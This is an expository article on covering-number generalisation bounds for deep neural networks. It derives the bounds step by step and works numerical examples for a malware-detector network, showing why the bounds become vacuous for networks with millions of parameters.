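# Covering-number generalisation bounds for deep networks and their use in security

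## What a covering-number guarantee says

A covering-number generalisation bound is a result from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a finite set of examples can establish about unseen examples. It limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. The limit depends on how many representative functions it takes to stand in for every function the classifier's design allows, and it is lower when fewer are needed. Deep neural networks, which compute their output through many layers of adjustable numbers called weights, allow a vast range of functions, and the number of representatives needed is usually vast too.

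### A classifier and its errors

A malware detector labels each file malicious or harmless. To train one, an engineer gathers n correctly labelled files, and a training procedure adjusts a network's weights until the network labels most of those files correctly. The hypothesis class is the set of functions that training could return. The network's layout and the permitted range of its weights determine this set before the engineer gathers any data.

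A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest one is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n training examples, and the risk is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Under the simple loss, the risk is the probability of a mistake. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. For example, a detector that mislabels 1% of its training files and would mislabel 6% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points.

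We can compute the empirical risk from the training data, but we cannot compute the risk itself. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* that this is because the distribution that generates the examples is unknown at the time of learning. They also warn that a small gap between the two risks does not imply a small error. A detector that flips a coin has a risk of 1/2 and an empirical risk close to 1/2, so the gap is almost zero.

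### Why it matters when someone chose the function

Suppose an engineer fixed the detector before collecting any files. Each file is then an independent trial with the same chance of a mistake, and the empirical risk estimates the risk as an opinion poll estimates public opinion. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²) for losses between 0 and 1. With 10,000 files and ε = 0.02, this is less than 0.0007. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that any fixed classifier generalises, since its error on fresh data is an unbiased estimate of its true error.

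A trained function's error on its training examples can understate its error on new ones, because the same examples were used to choose the function. If 1,024 detectors guess at random, independently of one another, on ten files, each has one chance in 1,024 of labelling all ten correctly, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Its perfect score would be due to luck, and it would still mislabel about half of new files on average.

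Von Luxburg and Schölkopf construct a more extreme case. Inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. The classifier stores the training examples, returns the stored label for those inputs, and returns +1 for all others. Its empirical risk is 0 and its risk is 1/2, the same as random guessing, however large n is. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which applies only to functions fixed before the data is drawn.

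The way out is to demand more. Uniform convergence is the property that empirical risk is close to risk for every function in the class at once. If that holds, it holds for whichever function training returns, by whatever route training got there. According to a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded the field, uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for the consistency of empirical risk minimisation, the method that picks the function with the lowest training error. (Consistency means that the risk approaches the best value attainable in the class as the sample grows without limit. It promises nothing about any particular finite sample.)

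Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, call a guarantee about a single fixed classifier a "test bound" and describe the best such bound as essentially perfectly tight. Guarantees for a whole class are looser, and for some classes they are impossible. Uniform convergence fails for the class of all functions, for example, because that class includes classifiers that memorise the training data. For a finite list of functions, the chance that any of them has a misleading training error is at most the sum of the chances for each one. A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, and a cover reduces the problem to a finite list.

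### Covers, and how to count one

If discs of radius ε completely cover an irregular blot on a sheet of paper, every point of the blot lies within ε of the centre of some disc, so the centres can stand in for all the points. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows such a region covered by sixteen discs. Sixteen are therefore enough for that region at that radius, though a better arrangement might need fewer.

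A cover of a class of functions at scale ε is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of at least one of them. The covering number is the size of the smallest cover at that scale. Some papers, including *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024), require the functions in the cover to belong to the class, while others let them lie outside it. Switching between the conventions changes ε by at most a factor of two.

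The covering number of a class with one parameter can be worked out by hand. Suppose the class contains every function f(x) = w·x with w between −1 and 1, where the input x ranges from 0 to 1. Two such functions differ most at x = 1, where the gap equals the difference between their values of w. Covering the class at scale 0.1 therefore means covering a line segment of length 2 with pieces of length 0.2. Ten pieces, centred at w = −0.9, −0.7, −0.5 and so on up to 0.9, cover the segment, while nine would cover a length of at most 1.8, so the covering number is 10. Halving the scale to 0.05 doubles the covering number to 20.

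Each additional parameter multiplies the number of points in the cover. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that a box of q parameters, each between −B and B, has a cover of at most ⌈B/ε⌉^q points, where the brackets mean rounding up and distance is the largest difference in any one parameter. At B = 1 and ε = 0.1, a thousand parameters give a one followed by a thousand zeros. The bounds depend on the logarithm of the covering number, called the metric entropy, which is also easier to handle. Ou and Bölcskei's proof uses base-2 logarithms (bits), whereas the textbook uses natural logarithms, so a covering number of 10 gives a metric entropy of 3.32 in the proof and 2.30 in the textbook.

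### How far apart are two functions?

"Within ε" means nothing until someone says how to measure the distance between two functions. Three distances matter for what follows:

- The domain infinity norm is the largest difference between the two functions over all possible inputs.
- The sample infinity norm is the largest difference over the n inputs of a sample.
- The root-mean-square distance on the sample is the square root of the average squared difference over those n inputs.

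Both sample distances compare functions only by their lists of n outputs. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines the covering number for a set of points in n-dimensional space, under any norm. *Network-size independent covering number bounds for deep networks* (2017) uses one condition for both distances, requiring the p-norm of the list of differences to be at most n^(1/p)·ε. Setting p = 2 gives the root-mean-square distance, and letting p go to infinity gives the sample infinity norm.

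The choice of distance matters even when two functions agree on nearly all inputs. Let f be 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, and let g be the same except between 0.500 and 0.501, where it equals 1. Their distance in the domain infinity norm is 1. If 100 inputs are drawn uniformly at random, there is about a 90% chance that none lands in the narrow strip, in which case the sample infinity distance and the sample root-mean-square distance are both 0. If exactly one lands there, the sample infinity distance is 1, while the root-mean-square distance is √(1/100) = 0.1.

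The domain infinity norm is never smaller than the sample infinity norm, which is never smaller than the root-mean-square distance, so the covering numbers follow the same order. The covering number can be infinite in the domain norm but finite in the sample norm. For example, if the strip can slide along the interval, the class contains one function for each position. Any two of these functions are at distance 1 in the domain infinity norm, so no finite cover exists at any scale below 1/2. On 100 sample points, though, the output list changes only when an edge of the strip passes a point, so the class produces at most 201 different lists.

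The smaller count can be enough to bound average error. By a lemma in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026), which refines an argument from the early 1990s, a bounded class has uniform convergence to within γ if its metric entropy on n points grows more slowly than n at every scale above γ/2. The sliding strip meets this condition because the logarithm of 2n + 1 grows much more slowly than n. Using sample distances makes the proof longer, because closeness on the training inputs does not directly imply closeness on new ones. Using the domain infinity norm shortens the proof but gives a larger count.

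The margin connects distances between scores to labels. A classification network usually computes one score per class and answers with the highest. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines the margin on an example as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so a negative margin means a mistake. If a malicious file scores 2.1 for "malicious" and 0.4 for "harmless", the margin is 1.7. Moving every score by at most ε moves the margin by at most 2ε, so a stand-in within 0.8 of this network on each score would still classify the file correctly. Covers in the sample infinity norm suit margins well because they limit the change on every training example, whereas a root-mean-square cover could allow a large change on a few.

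### The guarantee and its assumptions

A covering-number bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, every function in the class has risk at most its empirical risk plus a complexity term. In the basic version, this term grows with the square root of the ratio of metric entropy to n. It also includes an error proportional to ε, because a stand-in only approximates the function it replaces. The proof consists largely of balancing these two contributions.

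Suppose a detector has an empirical risk of 0.01, the complexity term is 0.03 and δ is 0.05. The bound then limits the detector's risk to 0.04. The value of δ concerns how the sample was drawn: if many teams each gathered their own n files, we would expect at most one team in twenty to get a sample on which some function in the class has a risk above its bound. It does not mean that the detector is right about 95% of files. The 0.04 is an average over files from the source, so a detector could miss every member of one rare malware family and still satisfy the bound. When the complexity term reaches 1, the bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

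People have wanted covering-number guarantees in security because malware and intrusion detectors run on unlabelled files and traffic, where a good score on past data is weak evidence of accuracy. A bound that holds for any distribution, and that an engineer can calculate before deployment, seems to offer an assurance that testing on known attacks cannot. *Formal Models and Convergence Analysis for Context-Aware Security Verification* (2025), for example, applies a related uniform-convergence bound to a classifier that flags software vulnerabilities, although its stated sample size omits a logarithmic factor that its starting inequality requires.

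The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- New examples come from the same source as the training examples, and the source does not change. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) compares a learner without this condition to an animal that has learned which plants are safe in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.
- The examples are independent draws. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think this safe for handwritten digits from many writers and badly wrong for drug discovery, where chemists hand-pick the compounds they test. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* concedes that real samples typically violate it. A thousand variants of one malware program are not a thousand independent examples.
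- Someone fixed the hypothesis class before looking at the data. An engineer who trains a network, finds that its largest weight is 0.7, and then declares the class to be "networks with weights up to 0.7" has let the data choose the class, and needs a further argument to cover that choice.
- The loss is bounded, and for the basic covering argument it must also change only gradually as the classifier's output changes.

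The list does not include the shape of the distribution, even though some kinds of input may hardly appear in the sample. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* explains why with the example of a coffee drinker who predicts the quality of untried coffees from past purchases and never buys any that cost less than one euro. The drinker has no data on cheap coffee but is also unlikely to need a prediction about it, so the gap in the data adds little to the risk. This argument assumes that the drinker's habits stay the same, whereas an attacker who picks the inputs can choose kinds that were rare in the sample.

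## Turning a cover into a bound on error

A cover approximates an infinite class of functions with N representative functions, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far each one's average training loss is likely to be from its expected loss. To extend this bound to the function that training returned, we need a loss that changes gradually with the score.

### A loss without a jump

Suppose a detector computes one score f(x) for each file and labels the file malicious when the score is positive. With the score for "harmless" fixed at 0, the margin is f(x) for a malicious file and −f(x) for a harmless one. The zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin falls through zero, so a stand-in whose score differs from the detector's by only 0.002 can misclassify a file that the detector classifies correctly.

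The ramp loss is 1 for a margin of 0 or less, 0 for a margin of γ or more, and falls in a straight line in between, so it has no such jump. With γ = 1, for example, a margin of 0.25 gives a loss of 0.75. A change of ε in the score changes the loss by at most ε/γ. The ramp loss is never smaller than the simple loss, so an upper limit on its expected value also limits the probability of a mistake. However, the detector's empirical risk is higher under the ramp loss, which also penalises files that the detector labels correctly by a small margin.

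### From the cover to the learned function

Before looking at any data, choose a cover of the hypothesis class at scale ε in the domain infinity norm. For one member g of the cover, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

P(risk of g ≥ empirical risk of g + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The chance that this happens to at least one of the N members is at most N times as large. Setting N·exp(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives

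t = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

So with probability at least 1−δ, every member of the cover has a risk below its empirical risk plus t.

Now let f be the function that training returned. Some member g is within ε of f on every possible input, so their losses differ by at most ε/γ on every example, whether or not it was in the training data. The risk of f is then at most the risk of g plus ε/γ, and the empirical risk of g is at most that of f plus ε/γ. Putting these together gives

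risk of f ≤ empirical risk of f + 2ε/γ + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The bound holds regardless of which member of the cover is nearest to f or how f was trained. For a network with one score per label, the margin can change by up to 2ε, so the middle term becomes 4ε/γ.

The bound depends on the cover's size, N, only through ln N. Squaring N doubles ln N, which raises the last term by at most 41%. But adding up the failure probabilities overestimates the chance that some member of the cover fails. Neighbouring members make nearly the same mistakes and so tend to fail on the same samples, which the sum counts once for each member that fails on them.

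An engineer can choose ε freely, because the two terms that depend on it do not involve the data. But the empirical risk depends on the margin scale γ. To pick the best of k values of γ after training, the engineer can prove the bound for each with failure probability δ/k, which adds ln k to the numerator.

### A classifier with ten weights

Suppose the score is w·x, with ten weights between −1 and 1 and ten inputs between 0 and 1. If each weight of a stand-in is within 0.001 of the detector's, the two scores differ by at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 on any input. A grid of 1,000 values per weight, spaced 0.002 apart, always contains such a stand-in. The cover then has N = 1,000^10 = 10^30 members, so ln N is about 69.

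With γ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the approximation term 2ε/γ is 0.02, and the last term is √((69.1 + 3.0)/20,000) = 0.060. The gap is therefore at most about 0.08. If the detector's average ramp loss on the training files is 0.05, the bound limits its error rate on new files to 13%.

The total depends on the scale as follows:

| Scale ε | Grid values per weight | ln N | 2ε/γ | Last term | Total |
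|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 46.1 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 69.1 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 92.1 | 0.002 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 115.1 | 0.0002 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

A grid ten times finer adds only 23 to ln N, so it is worth making ε small enough that the approximation term is negligible. A better arrangement than a grid would help little, because a comparison of volumes shows that any cover at ε = 0.01 needs at least 2 × 10^24 members. That makes ln N at least 56 and the total at least 0.074.

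The number of weights matters far more. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 inputs, the same calculation gives an ln N of about 11,500 and a total of 0.78. Deep networks usually have many more than 1,000 weights.

### Comparing two samples

The derivation fails for classes such as the sliding strip, which have no finite cover in the domain infinity norm. We could cover them only on the training inputs, but that cover would depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality would no longer apply to its members. The cover member closest to the learned function on the training inputs may also be far from it on new inputs.

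Symmetrisation gets round both problems by comparing the training sample with an imaginary second one. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, use it to prove a theorem that Bartlett first published in 1998. Let N∞(γ/2, 2n) be the largest covering number at scale γ/2, in the sample infinity norm, over all possible lists of 2n inputs. Consider the event that some function in the class has an error rate on new data more than t above the share of training examples on which its margin is below γ. The theorem states that the probability of this event is at most

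2 · N∞(γ/2, 2n) · exp(−nt²/8).

The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same source, and suppose the first sample is misleading about some function f. By Chebyshev's inequality, a cruder relative of Hoeffding's, the error rate of f on the second sample is within t/2 of its true value with probability at least 1/2, provided n is at least 2/t². A misleading first sample is therefore at most twice as likely as a gap of t/2 or more between the two samples. (For smaller n the theorem's limit exceeds 1, so there is nothing to prove.)
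2. Pair the first example of one sample with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. Since all 2n examples are independent draws from one source, the swaps don't change the probability of a gap. We can now hold the 2n examples fixed and treat only the coin tosses as random.
3. On 2n fixed inputs, each function is a list of 2n scores. Take the smallest cover of these lists at scale γ/2. Wherever f makes a mistake, its stand-in has a margin below γ/2, and wherever the stand-in has a margin below γ/2, f has a margin below γ. A gap of t/2 for f therefore implies a gap of at least t/2 for the stand-in, when we count its margins below γ/2 in both samples.
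4. For one stand-in, the gap depends only on the n coin tosses, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a gap to exp(−nt²/8). Multiplying by the size of the cover, and by 2 for the first step, gives the theorem.

Unlike the earlier bound, this one has no 2ε/γ term. The stand-in's scores can differ from f's by up to γ/2, but the margin allows for this difference because the theorem counts every training example on which f has a margin below γ as an error.

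Solving for t gives √(8(ln N + ln(2/δ))/n), which is about four times the last term of the simple bound for the same N. In the ten-weight example, 21 grid values per weight are enough at scale 1/2, so ln N is 30.4 and t is 0.165. Using the margin in the same way with a cover in the domain infinity norm requires no second sample and gives 0.041. The simple proof therefore gives a tighter bound for any class whose domain cover is similar in size to its sample cover.

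The two-sample proof is worth using when the domain cover is infinite or much larger than the cover on n inputs. Anthony and Bartlett analyse the functions from [0,1] to [0,1] whose total movement, up and down, is at most V. For V = 2 this class includes every sliding strip, so it has no finite domain cover at small scales. Its metric entropy on n inputs grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of n, so the theorem gives a useful limit once n is large enough. If a class can produce every list of scores between 0 and 1, its covering number on n inputs is roughly (1/ε)^n. Its metric entropy then grows in proportion to n, and the limit stays large however much data is used.

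Anthony and Bartlett also improve the theorem by clipping every score to within γ of the decision threshold before computing the covering number. Variation far from the threshold doesn't affect the labels, but it can make the cover larger. If the scores on a single input are unbounded, the covering number on that input is infinite before clipping and at most 4 afterwards. Leboeuf and colleagues adapt the theorem to more than two labels. They also replace the Hoeffding step with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the exact probability of each split when a fixed number of errors is divided at random between two samples.

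The theorem is only useful if few training examples have small margins. Ordinary training tends to keep that number low, as Anthony and Bartlett show for scores between 0 and 1 with a threshold of 1/2. If the mean squared error on the training data is below s, the share of examples with a margin below γ is less than s/(1/2 − γ)². A mean squared error of 0.01 therefore guarantees that fewer than 16% of examples have a margin below 0.25.

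### Random signs and many scales

The coin tosses in the two-sample proof lead to another way of measuring a class. Give each training example a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose outputs match the signs best. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this best match:

average over signs of [ the largest value, over all f in the class, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

where zᵢ is the i-th example and σᵢ its sign. A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because a fixed list of outputs matches random signs no better than chance. A class that can output every pattern of +1 and −1 has a complexity of 1.

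We apply Rademacher complexity to the losses of the functions in the class. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1−δ, every function's risk is at most the sum of its empirical risk, twice the Rademacher complexity averaged over samples, and √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). A second version uses the complexity on the actual training sample and replaces the last term with 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Because this version depends on the actual inputs, it can be smaller than a bound that must hold for every distribution.

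Sometimes algebra bounds the complexity without a cover. For linear functions whose weight vectors have length at most B, on inputs of length at most C, Ma, Lin and Wang (2021) derive an upper bound of BC/√n in *Machine Learning Theory*. In the ten-weight example both lengths are at most √10, so the complexity is at most 10/100 = 0.1. The ramp loss with γ = 1 does not increase the complexity, so the bound on the gap is about 0.21.

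For other classes they start from a cover. Suppose all outputs are between −1 and 1, and let N(ε) be the covering number in root-mean-square distance on the sample. The Rademacher complexity is then at most

ε + √(2 ln N(ε) / n).

The first term allows for the difference between a function and the member of the cover that stands in for it. This difference adds a full ε only if it lines up perfectly with the random signs, which Ma and colleagues point out is rarely the case. The second term bounds how well any member of the cover can match the signs.

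Chaining treats the difference more carefully. Start with a coarse cover and approximate each function by its nearest member. Then approximate what is left using a cover at half the scale, then half of that, and so on. A function becomes a coarse stand-in plus a series of ever smaller corrections. There are many possible corrections at the fine scales, but each is small and can match the signs only slightly. Adding up the contributions gives Dudley's integral:

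Rademacher complexity ≤ 12 ∫₀^∞ √(ln N(ε) / n) dε.

Chaining avoids much of the looseness that comes from adding up failure probabilities as if the functions were unrelated, because neighbouring functions share their coarse approximations and differ only in small corrections.

How much chaining gains depends on how fast the metric entropy grows as the scale shrinks. For a class with d parameters, ln N(ε) is roughly d·ln(1/ε). The single-scale bound then shrinks like √(d·ln(n/d)/n) and Dudley's integral like √(d/n), so chaining removes a logarithm. The gain is much larger if ln N(ε) grows like 1/ε². The single-scale bound then shrinks like n^(−1/4), which means 16 times as much data to halve it. With chaining it shrinks like n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, and about four times as much data is enough. (The integral itself is infinite in this case. A standard variant stops at a smallest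 scale and adds four times that scale.)

Chaining improves the bound for large n, but at smaller n the constant 12 can outweigh the gain. If ln N(ε) is exactly 1/ε² and outputs are between −1 and 1, then at n = 10,000 the single-scale bound on the complexity is 0.24 and the chained bound is 0.54. The chained bound is smaller only when n is above about a million, and at n = 100 million it is 0.011, compared with 0.024 for the single-scale bound. In the ten-weight example, Dudley's integral with the grid count gives a gap of about 0.77, nearly ten times the result of the simple derivation. An engineer who needs a bound for a particular detector should therefore calculate both.

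### Why choose the infinity norm

Dudley's integral can use root-mean-square covers, which can be far smaller than infinity-norm covers. For example, detectors that each output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it produce 10,001 different lists of outputs on 10,000 distinct inputs in increasing order. At scale 0.1, a cover in the sample infinity norm needs a stand-in for every list, because any two lists differ by 1 on at least one input. A cover needs only 50 stand-ins in root-mean-square distance and 5 in average absolute difference. The metric entropies, using natural logarithms, are 9.2, 3.9 and 1.6 respectively.

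The saving is limited, though. Anthony and Bartlett compare the counts using the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every pattern of high and low scores with a given clearance. At scale ε, the metric entropy for the average absolute difference is at least one-eighth of this dimension at clearance 16ε. The metric entropy for the sample infinity norm is at most the dimension at clearance ε/4, times a factor that grows as the square of log n. If the dimension is similar at both clearances, an average-distance cover saves only logarithmic factors. They caution that in some classes the dimension rises so steeply as the clearance shrinks that the difference between the two scales matters.

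An average-distance cover is harder to combine with margins. If a stand-in is within 0.1 of the detector in root-mean-square distance, its score can still be off by 0.5 on up to 4% of the examples. A margin of γ = 1 no longer absorbs the approximation error on those examples, so the proof has to account for them separately.

The simplest proof needs the domain infinity norm because it compares the learned function with its stand-in on unseen inputs. This norm also makes it easy to track the difference between the two through a network's layers. If each output of one layer is within ε of the stand-in's corresponding output, and the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights in the next layer add up to at most B, then the unit's weighted sum changes by at most Bε. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not increase this difference. Neither does max pooling, which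 keeps only the largest number in a group. We can repeat the calculation layer by layer without knowing anything about the data.

A proof can also track root-mean-square errors through the layers, multiplying by each layer's spectral norm, but the resulting bound can depend more heavily on the size of the network. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) weakens this dependence by using the infinity norm for the margin loss, pooling and ReLU. When all the rows of the last weight matrix have about the same length, its bound grows with the square root of the number of labels, while an earlier bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky grows in proportion to the number of labels. For 1,000 labels, the factor is about 32 instead of 1,000.

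The domain infinity norm's most useful property for security is that it limits how much two functions differ even on inputs an attacker chooses. Suppose that f and g differ by at most ε everywhere, and an attacker finds the alteration of a file that gives f its highest loss. The same alteration gives g a loss at most ε/γ lower. The same holds with f and g swapped, so their worst losses differ by at most ε/γ. The simple derivation therefore applies to adversarial risk, the expected loss under such attacks, with the same N.

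Two functions that are close in average distance can still differ on many more inputs under attack. The earlier pair of functions differ by 1 on the strip between 0.500 and 0.501 and agree everywhere else, so their average absolute difference on uniformly drawn inputs is 0.001. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.01 can reach the strip from anywhere between 0.490 and 0.511, so under attack the two functions differ by 1 on 2.1% of inputs. The sample infinity norm is not enough either, because the altered inputs may not be in the sample, and a sample-based cover must also account for them.

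## Counting the cover of a deep network

The simple bound depends on the hypothesis class only through ln N, where N is the size of a cover in the domain infinity norm. For the classifier with ten weights, the cover came from a grid over the weights. The same method works for a deep network, but the grid has to be far finer because each later layer can amplify the effect of a small change in an early weight.

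In a fully connected ReLU network, each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and, except in the last layer, applies the ReLU function. The depth L is the number of layers of weights, and the width W is the largest number of inputs or units in any layer. Every weight and bias lies between −B and B, and every input lies between 0 and 1.

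Suppose a malware detector reads 1,000 measurements of a file, passes them through four hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and returns one score, so that W = 1,000 and L = 5. Each of the first four weight layers has a million weights and 1,000 biases, and the last has 1,000 weights and one bias, for a total of 4,005,001 parameters. Let B = 1 and the scale of the cover be ε = 0.01.

### Rounding every weight

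Rounding every weight and bias to a multiple of a small number η leaves only finitely many possible networks. Ou and Bölcskei round towards zero, so each parameter moves by less than η and stays between −B and B, which keeps the rounded networks in the hypothesis class. The rounded networks form a cover at scale ε if rounding changes the output by at most ε on every input.

A lemma from Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, limits this movement. If B is at least 1 and no parameter moves by more than η, the output moves by at most

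L · (W+1)^L · B^(L−1) · η.

We then choose η so that this is at most ε. Each parameter has about 2B/η possible values, so the metric entropy is at most the number of parameters times the logarithm of 2B/η.

Only the factor in front of η in this procedure is specific to ReLU networks. *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond* (2022) states the general principle that a grid over a box of weights gives a cover of the functions whenever a change in the weights changes the function by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

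### Where the power of L comes from

The factor (W+1)^L decides how fine the grid must be, and we can derive it by following the rounding error through the network. Suppose the outputs of one layer are at most M in size, with M at least 1, and rounding has changed each of them by at most e. For the next layer,

new M ≤ (W+1) · B · M,

new e ≤ W · B · e + (W · M + 1) · η.

The term W·B·e bounds the error passed on from the previous layer, since the absolute values of a unit's W incoming weights add up to at most W·B. The other term bounds the error from rounding the unit's own weights and bias. Each weight is wrong by up to η, and the unit multiplies that error by an input of size up to M. The ReLU function increases neither the size of the outputs nor the error.

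In the malware detector, a unit in the first hidden layer can output at most 1,001, with an error of at most 1,001η. A unit in the second layer can output up to about a million. It can multiply the first layer's error by 1,000, which gives about a million η, and rounding its own weights adds up to about another million η because they act on inputs of up to 1,001. Its error is therefore at most 2 × 1,001² × η. This bound grows to 3 × 1,001³ × η after three layers and to 5 × 1,001⁵ × η, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ × η, at the output.

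The factor L arises because every layer contributes about equally to this total. Later weights amplify a rounding error in an early layer, and a rounding error in a late layer multiplies inputs that earlier layers have already made very large.

*Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves a similar lemma, also by induction over the layers. Its factor is L(W+2)·W^(L−1) when weights and inputs are at most 1 in size. For the detector, the two factors differ by less than 1%.

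Both lemmas describe the worst case, in which every weight is as large as allowed and no two contributions cancel. The class includes this case. If every weight, bias and input is 1, the score is about 10¹⁵. A trained detector is very unlikely to behave like this, but the cover must include a stand-in for every function that the weight limits permit.

### The bound for five layers

For the output to move by at most 0.01, η can be at most 0.01 / (5 × 1,001⁵), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Rounding down to a power of two gives a grid spacing of 2⁻⁵⁹. The range from −1 to 1 then contains about 2⁶⁰ grid values, so each parameter takes 60 bits to specify. This grid is 64 times finer than the spacing of 64-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

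Multiplying 4,005,001 parameters by 60 bits gives a metric entropy of about 2.4 × 10⁸ bits, or 1.67 × 10⁸ in natural units. With n = 60,000 training files, the last term of the simple bound is

√(1.67 × 10⁸ / 120,000) ≈ 37.

The bound is therefore vacuous. The confidence level makes no practical difference, because δ = 0.05 adds only 3 to the 167 million in the numerator. The engineer would need more than 83 million files to bring the term below 1, and about 3 × 10¹⁰ to bring it down to 0.05.

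Ou and Bölcskei turn the same argument into a formula for all widths and depths. For ε below 1/2, the metric entropy in bits is at most

30 · W² · L · log₂((W+1)^L · B^L / ε).

The formula is convenient for studying growth but loose for a particular network. It gives 8.5 × 10⁹ bits for the detector, about 35 times the direct count, and a complexity term of 221. The constant 30 is the product of three factors, each from a simplification. A factor of 5 comes from a general limit on the number of networks of every allowed size, a factor of 3 from rounding up the number of bits per parameter, and a factor of 2 from absorbing the L in front of (W+1)^L. A lower bound of the same form holds for large enough networks, so a better cover could improve only the constant.

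### Doubling the depth or the width

The table repeats the direct count for larger detectors, with B, ε and n unchanged. Doubling the width also doubles the number of inputs.

| Width | Weight layers | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Metric entropy (bits) | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 4,005,001 | 60 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9,010,001 | 111 | 1.00 × 10⁹ | 76 |
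| 2,000 | 5 | 16,010,001 | 65 | 1.04 × 10⁹ | 78 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 36,020,001 | 121 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 159 |

Doubling the depth multiplies the metric entropy by 4.2, and doubling the width multiplies it by 4.3. The extra width quadruples the number of weights but adds only five bits to each, because the bits needed per weight grow with the logarithm of the width. The extra depth slightly more than doubles the number of weights, and each needs nearly twice as many bits because the error passes through twice as many layers.

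A network of width W and depth L has about W²L weights. Each needs about L·log₂ W bits, plus a smaller amount that depends on ε, so the total number of bits grows like W²L²·log W. Depth appears squared because it increases both the number of weights and the precision each one needs. Doubling a detector's depth therefore requires about four times as many training files to keep the same complexity term.

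### Can a more careful count save the bound?

A coarser cover helps very little, even though sixty bits per parameter seems wasteful. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 saves three bits per parameter and lowers the complexity term from 37 to 36, but it also raises the approximation term 2ε/γ from 0.02 to 0.2 at γ = 1.

Smaller weights help more. The lemma requires B to be at least 1, but we can apply the layer-by-layer calculation directly to a class whose weights and biases are at most 0.05. Each layer then multiplies the error from the previous layer by 50 instead of 1,000. Each parameter needs about 39 bits, and the complexity term falls to 30.

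We could also count the networks that a computer can actually store. If every parameter is a 32-bit number, it can take at most 2³² values, so the class is finite. We can then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each network with the simple loss, without a cover, a margin or an approximation term. The complexity term is then 27. Ou and Bölcskei analyse covers of networks with such rounded weights and find that the metric entropy behaves as it does for real-valued weights at coarse scales, but stops growing at fine scales, at a level proportional to W²L times the number of bits per weight.

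The bound stays above 1 even with the most extreme rounding. If every parameter is either +1 or −1, each takes one bit to specify, so the metric entropy is 4,005,001 bits and the complexity term is still 4.8. With 60,000 training files, that term falls below 1 only if the network has fewer than about 173,000 one-bit parameters. The detector has 67 parameters per training file, regardless of precision.

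That leaves the number of parameters. Engineers often set most of a network's weights to zero, and the cover then needs to count only the rest. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* bounds the covering number of such sparse networks, and its formula gives 82 bits for each remaining parameter of the detector. About 60 of these bits give the parameter's value, and the other 22 are enough to record which of the detector's roughly four million positions it occupies. Because the count includes every choice of positions, the bound still holds if the engineer decides which weights to remove after looking at the data. If 99% of the detector's parameters are zero, the complexity term is 4.4. It falls below 1 when about 2,100 parameters remain.

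Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, reduce the number of parameters by using the same weights at many positions. Lin and Zhang's *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a two-by-two filter sliding over a three-by-four input. Written as an ordinary layer, the filter becomes a matrix with 72 entries, of which 48 are zero and the other 24 are copies of the filter's four weights. A weight-rounding cover therefore rounds four numbers instead of 72. The reduction is large for big images, but a convolutional network with millions of distinct weights still has the same difficulty as the detector.

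The cover also counts many functions more than once. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer's d units can be ordered in d! ways, where d! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to d. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, therefore divides the size of the cover by d! for each hidden layer. For a layer of 128 units, d! is about 10²¹⁵.

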